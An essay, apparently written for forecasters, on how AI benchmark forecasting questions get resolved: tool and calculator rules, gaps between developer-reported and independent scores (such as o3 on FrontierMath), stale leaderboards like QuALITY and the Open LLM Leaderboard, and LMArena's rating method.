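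The score that settled the 2023 part came from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each problem. A majority vote over those solutions scored 69.6%. Best-of-n selection, which chose the solution that a trained grader rated highest, raised the score to 78.2%. The grader was trained on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. It estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to grade the whole solution.

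The higher score didn't count because the forecasting rules prohibited any use of the test set in training. Lightman and colleagues had trained the grader on 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, partly to keep it from overfitting to the official training problems. They tested it on the other 500, which was reasonable for their purposes because the grader hadn't trained on those. The majority vote didn't use the grader, so the question resolved at the majority-vote score of 69.6%.

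This changed how accurate the forecasts looked. The middle half of the Metaculus community's forecast ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, with a median of 76.3%. The actual result of 69.6% fell just below that range, while 78.2% would have been inside it and above the median. Sampling error could also have mattered. On 500 problems, a score of 69.6% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the same system might well have scored 71% or 72% on all 5,000 and landed inside the range. None of this changes the resolution, but it is a reason not to read much into a result that fell about one point outside the range.

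In August 2023 Zhou and colleagues published their score of 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter. It came too late for the June deadline but could affect the questions for later years. In 2022 the community's median forecast for June 2024 was 83%, so if the code interpreter counted, the score had passed that level ten months early.

A reader of Steinhardt's public review of the forecasts asked whether the new result counted, because they had found nothing in the Metaculus text that excluded it. One of the benchmark's authors replied that calculators and scripts had never been allowed and that this had been clear since early 2022. The author cited a comment under Barnett's question about the best score by 2025, but conceded that the other question might not have that restriction.

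The author had good reasons for wanting to restrict tools. The answer to many of the hardest competition problems is one of about a thousand possibilities, so a short script can try them all, and the test then mostly measures whether a model can write the script. The competitions ban calculators, and the benchmark's organisers also banned them when they measured human performance. The author was happy to allow calculators on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects, because many of the exams it draws on permit them.

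Another commenter thought that tools should count, given the benchmark's ultimate purpose, and pointed out that a neural network could contain something like a calculator anyway. The author answered that a "no calculators" rule in an exam has never banned mental arithmetic. That seems right to me about exam rules, but we can't infer from it which ability forecasters had in mind.

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues give some support to both sides. Asking the model to check its answers in words lowered its score slightly, from 69.7% to 69.3%, while asking it to check them with code raised the score to 73.5%. So the code did something the model couldn't do by itself. But letting the model write code only once per problem added just 6.9 points over no code at all. It did better when it could run a program, look at the output and fix its mistakes, which takes more than setting up a simple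 script.

The reader had the better case under the written rules, because forecasters can't be expected to find a restriction in a comment under a different question. In his own July 2022 forecast, Steinhardt had listed calculators among the things that might raise the score. He put the chance that somebody would try one at about 50% if an industry lab published a paper on mathematics. Anyone who read that would have assumed that the judge would accept calculators.

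Nearly identical scores can come from very different conditions. GPT-4 scored 69.7% with code and one attempt per problem, and OpenAI's related model scored 69.6% with no code and a vote over 1,860 attempts. The argument lost most of its importance as models improved. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% at the end of 2024, which left little room for a calculator to help. A bet on the same benchmark, *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, had avoided the problem by including a "no-calculator rule" in its full title. The word "ensemble" allows several models to work together.

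### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without images

Web search is probably the most important tool on Humanity's Last Exam, because it lets a model look up obscure facts that it would otherwise have to know or work out. A model's score with search therefore measures different abilities from its score without tools.

The title of Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), the question about scores before 2026, excludes text-only results, but "an AI" could mean a model with or without tools. The community's median forecast was 64.6% with 14 forecasters. Metaculus later showed 55.4% with 24 forecasters, then 49.5% around November 2025, when the middle half of the forecast lay between 44.7% and 56.7%.

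For a score of around 50%, confusing the text-only subset with the full exam could produce an error of up to 7 points, more than half the width of that range. Roughly 2,150 of the 2,500 questions don't need an image, so a model that scores 50% on those has about 1,075 correct answers. Its score on the full exam is 43% if it gets every image question wrong and 57% if it gets them all right. A model that can't process images would score 43%. The standard error of a 50% score on 2,500 questions is only one point, so luck matters much less here than it does on FrontierMath Tier 4.

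A forecaster should therefore check which questions a headline score for this exam covers before comparing it with the Metaculus forecast. Converting a text-only score to a full-exam score requires a separate score for the image questions, and without one a forecaster can only estimate a range.

### Putting the conditions in the question

A question writer can prevent most of these arguments with a short paragraph. For Humanity's Last Exam, it might read:

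> The score must cover all 2,500 questions. The system submits one final answer to each and gets no feedback from the grader. It may generate several answers and choose among them. It may run code but may not search the web. Computing costs may not exceed $20 per question. If the tester reports several runs of the same configuration, their average score is used.

The $20 limit is arbitrary, but some limit is useful because a vote over 1,860 attempts is a very different achievement from a single quick answer. The sentence about feedback separates voting from pass@k without listing every method of selection. A writer who cares about knowledge rather than research skills might ban code as well, and one who cares about practical usefulness might allow everything. The rules should also cover scores published without enough detail to check these conditions. Otherwise the moderator has to guess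 whether the developer used search.

The alternative is to let any system count. The AI Digest rules that Manifold reproduced for FrontierMath come close to this, since a system qualifies if it works within realistic deployment constraints and has no unfair advantage over the humans in the comparison. A good reason to allow tools is that people who use AI for mathematics or programming will give it tools if they help, so a score without them can understate what the technology can do. The moderator also doesn't have to prove that a company did not use a calculator.

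But under this rule, people are forecasting engineering and spending as well as better models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its best score on MATH had doubled by August without a new generation of models. Anyone who forecast only improvements in the underlying models would have missed nearly all of that increase.

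## Scores reported by developers and scores measured by others

Whoever runs a test chooses the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget. For a new model, the tester is usually the company selling it. A self-reported score is one that the model's developer measured and published, while an independent evaluation is one that someone else ran. A reproduced score is one that outsiders get by repeating the developer's method as closely as the published details allow, but most outside testers apply their own method to every model.

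Many scores fall between these two categories. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Developers also publish their rivals' scores next to their own, often without running the rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), found that 22 used at least some comparison scores from other reports. For eight of the reports, the developers reran the rival models under a single setup, and eight reports included some third-party evaluation.

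### Why honest measurements differ

The harness usually affects scores most. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The programming interface used to connect to the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between interfaces on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user.

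Effort settings can change a score just as much. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed the score of its older GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then considered changing it back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

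Testers also leave out items. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of the 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23.

Finally, the model may change between the developer's test and the public release, which is one explanation for the best-known disagreement between a developer's score and an independent one.

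### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that the public couldn't use yet. It reported that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, up from about 2% for earlier models. On the same day, Epoch AI added a line thanking OpenAI for its support to its paper on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved, and according to Fortune (2025), one of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this on the forum LessWrong.

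Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

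Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms in more detail. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It could see the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the problem statements, so that Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50 problems when it published the terms. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

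Several commenters pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems wasn't enough, because a company could still run the benchmark repeatedly during development and keep whichever changes raised the score. OpenAI's side denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

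Epoch AI could not run that evaluation until OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. It published the results on April 18, and o3 scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's result, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). Glazer observed that the announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Epoch AI had measured o3-mini at 11%, and he was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

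OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 could use a very large amount of computing power on each problem. His colleague Wenda Zhou said that OpenAI had optimised the released version for cost and real-world use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Evidence from another benchmark supports Zhou's explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview on ARC Prize's reasoning tests.

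Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's runs, suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing, or a different problem set, possibly the early set of 180 problems rather than the later set of 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would still score 15.5%. The rest of the drop to 10% must then have another cause, and luck is unlikely to be enough, because the gap between 25% and 10% is about four times its standard error.

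Epoch AI later gave 18.7% as the highest score it had recorded for o3. In November 2025 it had increased tenfold the amount of text a model may read and write per problem and rerun some of the stronger models, which may be why this figure is higher. The different problem set could explain the whole gap between 25% and 18.7%, since o3 would have needed to solve only nine of the 110 extra problems. Still, OpenAI's number was most likely a genuine score for a combination of model and computing budget that customers never got.

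### Starting from one tester's score and ending on another's

OpenAI announced o3 while AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open, from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. The organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, raised the starting score for FrontierMath from 2% to 24% (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). They marked the new figure as unconfirmed because it was their estimate of what o3 would score at no more than the cost of a human.

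Epoch AI reports that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points below the final result, and the median from after it was about 10 points above. The final result, 40.7%, came from Epoch AI's tests, while the survey's starting score, 24%, came from OpenAI's. The best score rose by 17 points in 2025 if measured from OpenAI's 24%, but by 22 points if measured from Epoch AI's own 18.7%. Someone who correctly expected a rise of 22 points and added it to the survey's starting score would have answered 46%, about five points too high.

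A similar mismatch probably made a better-known forecast, *AI 2027*, less accurate. This scenario of rapid AI progress started from a score of 72% on SWE-bench Verified and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The starting score was apparently the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for the unreleased o3. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count that score because, they say, it allowed the best of five attempts, and they put the record in December 2024 at 62%. (Lifland worked on both the survey and *AI 2027*.) Measured from 62%, the score rose 12.5 points, close to the 13 that *AI 2027* had predicted. Points may be harder to gain at higher scores, so some of this agreement could be luck, but most of the error seems to have come from the starting score.

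### The best score among the models somebody tested

A question about "the best score by any AI" can only resolve on a score that exists. If A is the set of all eligible systems, S is the set that somebody has tested, and Yₘ is the score that system m gets when tested, then

max{Yₘ : m in S} ≤ max{Yₘ : m in A}.

An untested model can therefore make the record too low but never too high.

METR's RE-Bench had the same problem, since nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on it. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, and the overall score is the average over the tasks. The survey asked about the "original 7" tasks, but AI Digest resolved the question using a Gemini 3 Pro result that covered only five of them. That result was 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1.

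The two missing tasks could have changed the answer a lot. Gemini's average of 1.13 over five tasks is a total of 5.65. If it had gained nothing on the other two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If the missing tasks were the two with the highest estimated maximums (2.53 and 2.51) and Gemini had reached both maximums, its average would have been 1.53.

Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* divided the possible scores into ranges and used AI Digest as its source. Gemini's average of 1.13 on five tasks fell in the range from 1.0 to 1.2. A seven-task average would have stayed in that range only if Gemini had averaged between about 0.68 and 1.37 on the two missing tasks. The community estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) was 0.933, which looks too low against 1.13 but would have been exactly right if Gemini had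 averaged 0.44 on the missing tasks.

AI Digest had used a partial result before. In May 2025 its best RE-Bench score, for OpenAI's o4-mini, also covered five tasks, and the organisers had read it off a graph by eye.

A recorded score can also change after a question seems settled. When Epoch AI edited the OSWorld result in its review from 66.3% to 72.6%, the error of the median forecast doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The new figure was just above the 72.4% that computer-science students had achieved on the original tasks, so the edit would have changed the answer to a question on whether AI would beat that human score by the end of 2025 from No to Yes.

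### What developers choose to publish

Developers don't have to publish every score they measure. For a question about the best score, this matters only when they withhold a good score, because a poor one couldn't have decided the question. Many people in the survey expected developers to withhold good scores on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. These respondents thought a high score would suggest dangerous hacking abilities and bring unwelcome scrutiny.

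They were wrong. The best published score reached 82%, while the median forecast was 62%. Epoch AI thinks this expectation was one of the two main reasons for the low forecasts. The survey also gave an outdated starting score of 35%, because its organisers did not know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If forecasters had expected the same 27-point rise from 45%, their median would have been 72%, halving the error.

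A more common problem is that developers publish the best of several runs or settings. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it noted that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that a company can rerun an evaluation under different conditions very quickly, and that better numbers help its marketing.

Published scores may also change within hours. In the first archived copy of the Astra announcement, from 2:23 p.m. on September 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. By 5:17 p.m. its score was 78%, and the next day it was 83%. These percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the 41 private problems. A moderator using this page to resolve a question with an 85% threshold for Fable would have resolved it Yes in the early afternoon and No by the evening. A rule that uses a developer's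 "first published results" would have required a figure that OpenAI changed the same afternoon. OpenAI said its fixes gave its best estimate of each available model's performance, and some of its other changes favoured Anthropic.

### How large the gap usually is

Epoch AI compared reported scores with its own measurements on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

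| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers did report were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

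The comparison can't detect small exaggerations, though. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a difference has to exceed 5 points to count as significant. These standard errors also seem to include random variation from the choice of questions, even though both sides used the same ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive difference. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" Llama 4's benchmark results, yet the difference here is only one standard error.

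Larger gaps occur on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings.

GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier tests to repeat, because the model only chooses one of four letters. On FrontierMath, where harnesses and computing budgets matter much more, OpenAI's higher scores were 6 to 15 points above Epoch AI's for o3 and 21 points above for o3-mini. A forecaster might reasonably subtract a point or two from a self-reported GPQA score, but no single discount would suit every benchmark.

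### Requiring an independent evaluation

A question could accept only scores that someone other than the developer has measured. This makes it harder for a company to get a favorable resolution from a generous private setup, and models are more likely to be tested under the same conditions. The main drawback is delay. For a question on whether any model announced by the end of 2024 could score at least 15% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's number gave an immediate Yes. Under an independent-only rule, the moderator would have had to wait until April 2025, when a score of about 10% would have led to a No. Epoch AI's later figure of 18.7% would have reversed that.

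Independent testers can also score a model too low, especially when they're in a hurry. In July 2025 Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the 48 private problems of the original Tier 4, and connection errors affected eight of them. Epoch generally marked such problems as wrong, and Grok 4 scored 2%, or one correct answer. With eight more correct answers, it would have scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro lost ten of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 to similar errors and scored 38%. Solving all ten would have raised its score to about 41%, slightly above the record that settled the 2025 question.

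Testing every important new model is also expensive, and developers pay for some of the tests. xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation, although Epoch AI says it kept full editorial independence. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) also lists an evaluation of Gemini Deep Think that Google DeepMind commissioned. The question leaves out any model that no outsider has the time, money or access to test.

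A reasonable compromise is to give independent testers a fixed period after the deadline, perhaps 90 days, and to use their score if they publish one. Otherwise, the developer's score could count if it clears the threshold by a margin suited to the benchmark. Three points would probably be enough for GPQA Diamond, while FrontierMath in early 2025 needed at least 15. The margin would sometimes make the question resolve No when the model had reached the threshold, so forecasters need to know about it from the start.

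The starting score shown to forecasters should also come from the tester who will supply the final score, with the same settings where possible. That wasn't possible for o3 in December 2024, and marking OpenAI's score as unconfirmed was about the best AI Digest could do.

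## Leaderboards and score collections that stop updating

An independent score can settle a question only if it appears on the page the moderator checks. When people stop updating a leaderboard, the page usually stays online, and its top score still looks like the current record. A moderator who relies on it gets the best score as of the last update, which may be well below the best score at the deadline.

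### How scores reach the page

Some maintainers run the models themselves. All the scores then come from one harness, and the maintainers can regrade every model if they discover a grading error, but each new model takes money and staff time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran its Open LLM Leaderboard this way. In 2024 a member of the team told users that discussions about contamination had been on hold while the team prepared to release other evaluation software. The team also wanted to hire an intern because it was "stretched quite thin", according to a discussion on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness* reports that users could submit open models to the company's more specialised leaderboards, but that Hugging Face generally chose which closed models, which outsiders can't download, to include.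 A closed model may therefore be missing just because nobody at the company picked it.

Other maintainers wait for developers to submit results. This is cheaper, but it works only while developers care about the test. Once they turn to a newer one, submissions stop and the page becomes outdated, even though nobody decided to close it. Some maintainers do close a leaderboard formally. The research institute Ai2 announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025, continuing to show past results but accepting no new ones.

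Volunteers can also copy scores out of research papers. They can cover far more tests than any one team could run, but their tables can mix scores from single attempts with scores from votes over many samples, and the tables fall behind as soon as the volunteers lose interest. Some collections copy from another leaderboard. Epoch AI takes its scores for ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast, from the test's public leaderboard, so its copy would stop updating if that leaderboard did.

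### Papers with Code and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Papers with Code was a free website that linked research papers to their code and gathered the papers' scores into tables. Coursera reports that the site shut down in July 2025, though its data is still public. It cites one of the site's creators as saying that the site had 1,500 leaderboards and more than 1,000 tasks.

The closure's effect on a question that names one of those tables depends on the question's deadline. If the deadline was June 2025, a moderator can still look up the answer in the saved data, although volunteers may not have entered the last few papers. If it was December 2025, the data lacks five months of results, and a moderator who followed the rules literally would report July's record as December's.

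Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, wrote in June 2026 that nobody had maintained the site since Meta acquired it and that he was working to revive it. His AI agents read papers and generate the leaderboards, and for now he checks the results himself. His checks are important for questions about the best score, because a single overstated result can create a false record. If the true record is 80%, misreading another paper's 75% as 57% leaves the record unchanged, but misreading it as 95% raises the record to 95%. A moderator should therefore check the top score against its paper before using it.

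The Open LLM Leaderboard changed several times before it closed. Hugging Face's evaluation team says on *OpenEvals* that it evaluated over 11,000 models for the leaderboard from 2023 on. In June 2024 the team replaced all the tests. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that some models had trained on data that included test material, and that some tests contained errors. One test treated a colon as the end of an answer, which cut off models that wrote long explanations.

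The new tests also had grading problems. In February 2025, Hugging Face regraded 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct answers to difficult mathematics problems over their formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average score on those problems rose by 4.66 percentage points and that some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. On March 14, Hugging Face employee burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead".

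A question written in early 2024 about the leaderboard's top average at the end of 2025 would have been very hard to resolve. Within nine months the team changed the tests, regraded thousands of models and stopped adding results. The alternatives that burtenshaw recommended don't help resolve it because they measure other things. For example, Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and GAIA tests AI agents. One user complained that developers of small open models no longer had an official place to compare their work.

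A question writer could choose the discontinued leaderboard by mistake. In June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* still recommended it for finding the best base models in English.

### QuALITY: one test, two verdicts

QuALITY is a four-option multiple-choice reading test from New York University. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads), which take a person around 25 minutes to read. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022) kept a question only if at least three of five careful readers chose the official answer. About half of the questions form the hard subset, which no more than two annotators answered correctly under time pressure.

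Besides accuracy, the test has an "SAT-style" score that penalises wrong answers. If a system gets a share a of the questions right and a share w wrong, and abstains on the rest, its score is

S = a − w/3.

Blind guessing gets a quarter of the answers right and three quarters wrong, for a score of zero. For a system that answers every question, the formula becomes S = (4a − 1)/3, where a is accuracy, so a three-point gain in accuracy raises the SAT-style score by four points.

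In February 2022, Eli Lifland (elifland, 2022) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the best score by January 1, 2025, in *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset*. The question resolved at 69.7, below the community forecast of 80.6 and just below the middle half of the forecast, which ran from 71.4 to 89.3. A system that answers every question must get 77.3% of the hard questions right to score 69.7, and 85.5% to score 80.6.

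The result is identical to the top hard-subset score on the test's leaderboard, NYU MLL's *QuALITY*, so the moderator very probably took it from there. That score belongs to a system from powerdrill.ai that selects relevant material from the passage and gives it to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The leaderboard was last updated in September 2024, more than three months before the deadline, and still showed that date in November 2025.

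The bigger problem was that few people submitted anything. From the start of 2022 to September 2024 the leaderboard gained only seven ranked entries, from universities, anonymous submitters and powerdrill.ai. None came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The two best systems, built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, use retrieval to pick out material for the model to read. Many models needed retrieval in 2021 because they couldn't take in a whole passage. A version of GPT-3.5 that could had been tested by January 2024, and it got 64.3% of the hard questions right. The leaderboard has no result for GPT-4 or any newer model reading the full passage. Some model of late 2024 could probably have beaten 69.7 if anyone had submitted it, but we can't tell from the leaderboard by how much.

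In November 2022 the maintainers added a score of 66.9 from Anthropic and Surge AI, which was higher than any ranked machine score at the time, but they left it unranked. The score came from the development questions, which developers can use to tune their systems, instead of the test questions.

*QuALITY (2021)* had announced that results would appear on two official leaderboards, one on the test's own page and one on SCROLLS, a collection of tests with long texts. In May 2023 the best accuracy on the hard subset was 43.8% on SCROLLS and 54.7% on the test's own page. A forecasting question about "the best score on the leaderboard" could have had two answers about 11 points apart.

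The forecast may have been stale too. The top row had been public since September, so anyone who checked it in December and expected the moderator to use it should have predicted a score very close to 69.7. But the community's middle range was still 18 points wide. Some of the 36 forecasters may not have returned to the question for a long time, and others may have expected a score from outside the leaderboard to count.

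By contrast, the community forecast was close to the result on a question about GPQA, the science test. *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025* (romeodean, 2024) had a community forecast of 87.6 and a result of 87.7, also on January 1, 2025. Developers routinely published GPQA scores when they launched a model, so forecasters didn't have to guess whether anyone would submit one.

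The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about QuALITY. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected. Superforecasters had given the actual outcome a probability of 20.1%, and subject experts 43.5%.

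Both conclusions could be right even if they rest on the same score, because the forecasts were made at different times. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, when the best SAT-style score on the hard subset was 39.6. The Metaculus community's forecast was 80.6 at the end of 2024. A score of 69.7 could easily have been higher than someone expected in 2022 and lower than someone expected two years later.

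The measure might also differ. The institute's summary gives neither the winning score nor the measure used, and the choice of measure matters a lot. The same GPT-4o system that scored 69.7 on Metaculus' measure got 83.1% of the whole test right.

The neglected leaderboard is a good explanation for Metaculus' low result, but it can't by itself explain why the institute found the result high. An artificially low score would also have made models look less surprising in the tournament. If the institute used the same leaderboard, its participants had underestimated AI reading ability by more than it reported. The QuALITY result was the least surprising of the four AI benchmark results the institute discusses. Superforecasters assigned probabilities of only 9.3% and 7.2% to the outcomes on MATH and MMLU, and 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

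The problem could return on a larger scale. Metaculus has the same question for January 1, 2030, and its 11 forecasters have a median of 97. To score 97, a system that answers everything would need almost 98% accuracy, while the human annotators got 89.1% of the hard questions right. If nobody has revived the old leaderboard and the moderator uses it again, the answer will still be 69.7, however well models can read by then.

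### MATH and MMLU: waiting for a resolution

Without a leaderboard, somebody has to search for the highest score, which can take a while. Two of the Metaculus questions copied from Steinhardt's forecasts, one on MMLU and one on MATH, closed on June 29, 2025. The MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), was due to resolve the next day but was still unresolved on November 3, about four months later. The MATH question was due to resolve on August 29 and was still unresolved on October 15.

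Neither page gives a reason for the delay, but the MATH rules would make any search slow. They accept a score from any paper or from a company's official channels, so after finding a high score, the moderator still has to be reasonably sure that nobody published a higher one before the deadline. Developers had less reason to advertise new results because the MATH record was already so high, and missing one paper could easily change the answer by a point. The old dispute about calculators could also affect the answer.

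When a question resolves late, forecasters wait longer to learn how they did, and the moderator's job gets harder because people revise web pages and papers after the deadline. Saving copies of the likely sources on the day the question closes would avoid much of that difficulty, even if nobody has time to resolve the question until much later.

### Two source clauses for Humanity's Last Exam

When a benchmark's record is rising quickly, a few months without leaderboard updates can change how a question resolves. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* lists 8.93% for a leading model of February 2025, and a year later the record was 38.3%. At that average pace of about 2.5 points a month, a leaderboard that stopped updating three months before the resolution date would be roughly seven points too low.

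An up-to-date leaderboard makes resolution easy. As soon as Scale AI's page showed 18.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, traders on the same market asked for the "above 10%" answer to be resolved. Scale AI helped create the exam and evaluates models on it.

A larger market, Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, would take the best score of 2025 from Scale's page "if it remains up to date". Otherwise, it would resolve by a consensus of reliable sources or of Manifold's moderators. The creator added these rules after traders asked who would decide whether a model had memorised the public questions. The creator had a large position in the market and wanted to remove their own discretion. One trader argued that Scale wouldn't list an obvious cheat because that would make its leaderboard useless.

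Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) resolves using the Humanity's Last Exam column of the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at approximately 5 p.m. Eastern Time on December 18. Stating the hour is useful when scores can change during an afternoon, as they did on OpenAI's Astra page. But the question has no rule for what happens if the dashboard is out of date or offline.

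The two clauses give different answers once something goes wrong:

| State of the named page at the deadline | Manifold, for 2025 | Good Judgment Open, for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Best score on Scale's page | Best score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard |
| Online, but months out of date | Consensus of sources or moderators | The old best score |
| Offline | Consensus of sources or moderators | No rule in the question |

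The first forecasts on Good Judgment Open left no room for a stale dashboard. They put all the probability on scores from 50% up to 75%, and none below 50%. The dashboard's best score when the question opened was 38.3%, so if the Center for AI Safety had stopped updating it that week, the correct answer would have been "less than 40%". (Hardly anyone had forecast at that point, so this says little about what a larger crowd would do.)

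Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) has rules for ties and acquisitions, but it should also have had one for an outdated dashboard. A tie goes to the model that reached the score first, according to a separate chart from the Center for AI Safety. If one company buys another, the successor counts in its place.

Manifold's clause handles more cases, but somebody has to decide what "up to date" means. A simple test would be whether the maintainers added a model in the 60 days before the deadline. The QuALITY leaderboard would have failed that test on January 1, 2025, and the moderator would have had to look elsewhere. But it would have passed with a deadline of October 1, 2024, because of the powerdrill.ai entry, even though no leading developer had submitted a model. A safer question would name three or four developers and require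 the page to include a model that each released in the last six months, if there is one.

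## Relative ratings: LMArena and markets on the best model

Some of the largest prediction markets on AI depend on LMArena, a leaderboard with no fixed set of tasks. A visitor to the site enters any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. People vote every day, so the leaderboard is rarely out of date. But unlike a score of 85% on a mathematics test, a rating of 1500 depends on how voters compare the model with others.

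The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and later became LMArena. *Arena (AI platform)* dates its incorporation as an independent company to April 2025 and its current name, Arena, to January 2026. Venture capital firms have invested heavily in it, and UA.News reports that its latest round, in October 2026, raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, and LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks, among the companies it works with. Traders should know about these business ties, though they don't mean that the ratings favour those companies.

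### From votes to ratings

The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast after that don't count, according to Contrary Research. Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their ratings:

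P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The number 400 is a convention from chess ratings that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. For a 20-point lead, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)) = 1/1.891, or 52.9%, so the higher-rated model should win about 53 of every 100 votes that aren't ties.

LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the original site, explains that the ratings come from a logistic regression, which finds the model strengths that make the full record of matchups and results most probable. The table shows the expected win rate for a given rating lead, and roughly how many decided votes between the two models are needed to distinguish that rate from a coin toss at the usual 95% level.

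| Lead in points | Share of decided votes won | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 |
| 11 | 51.6% | 3,800 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

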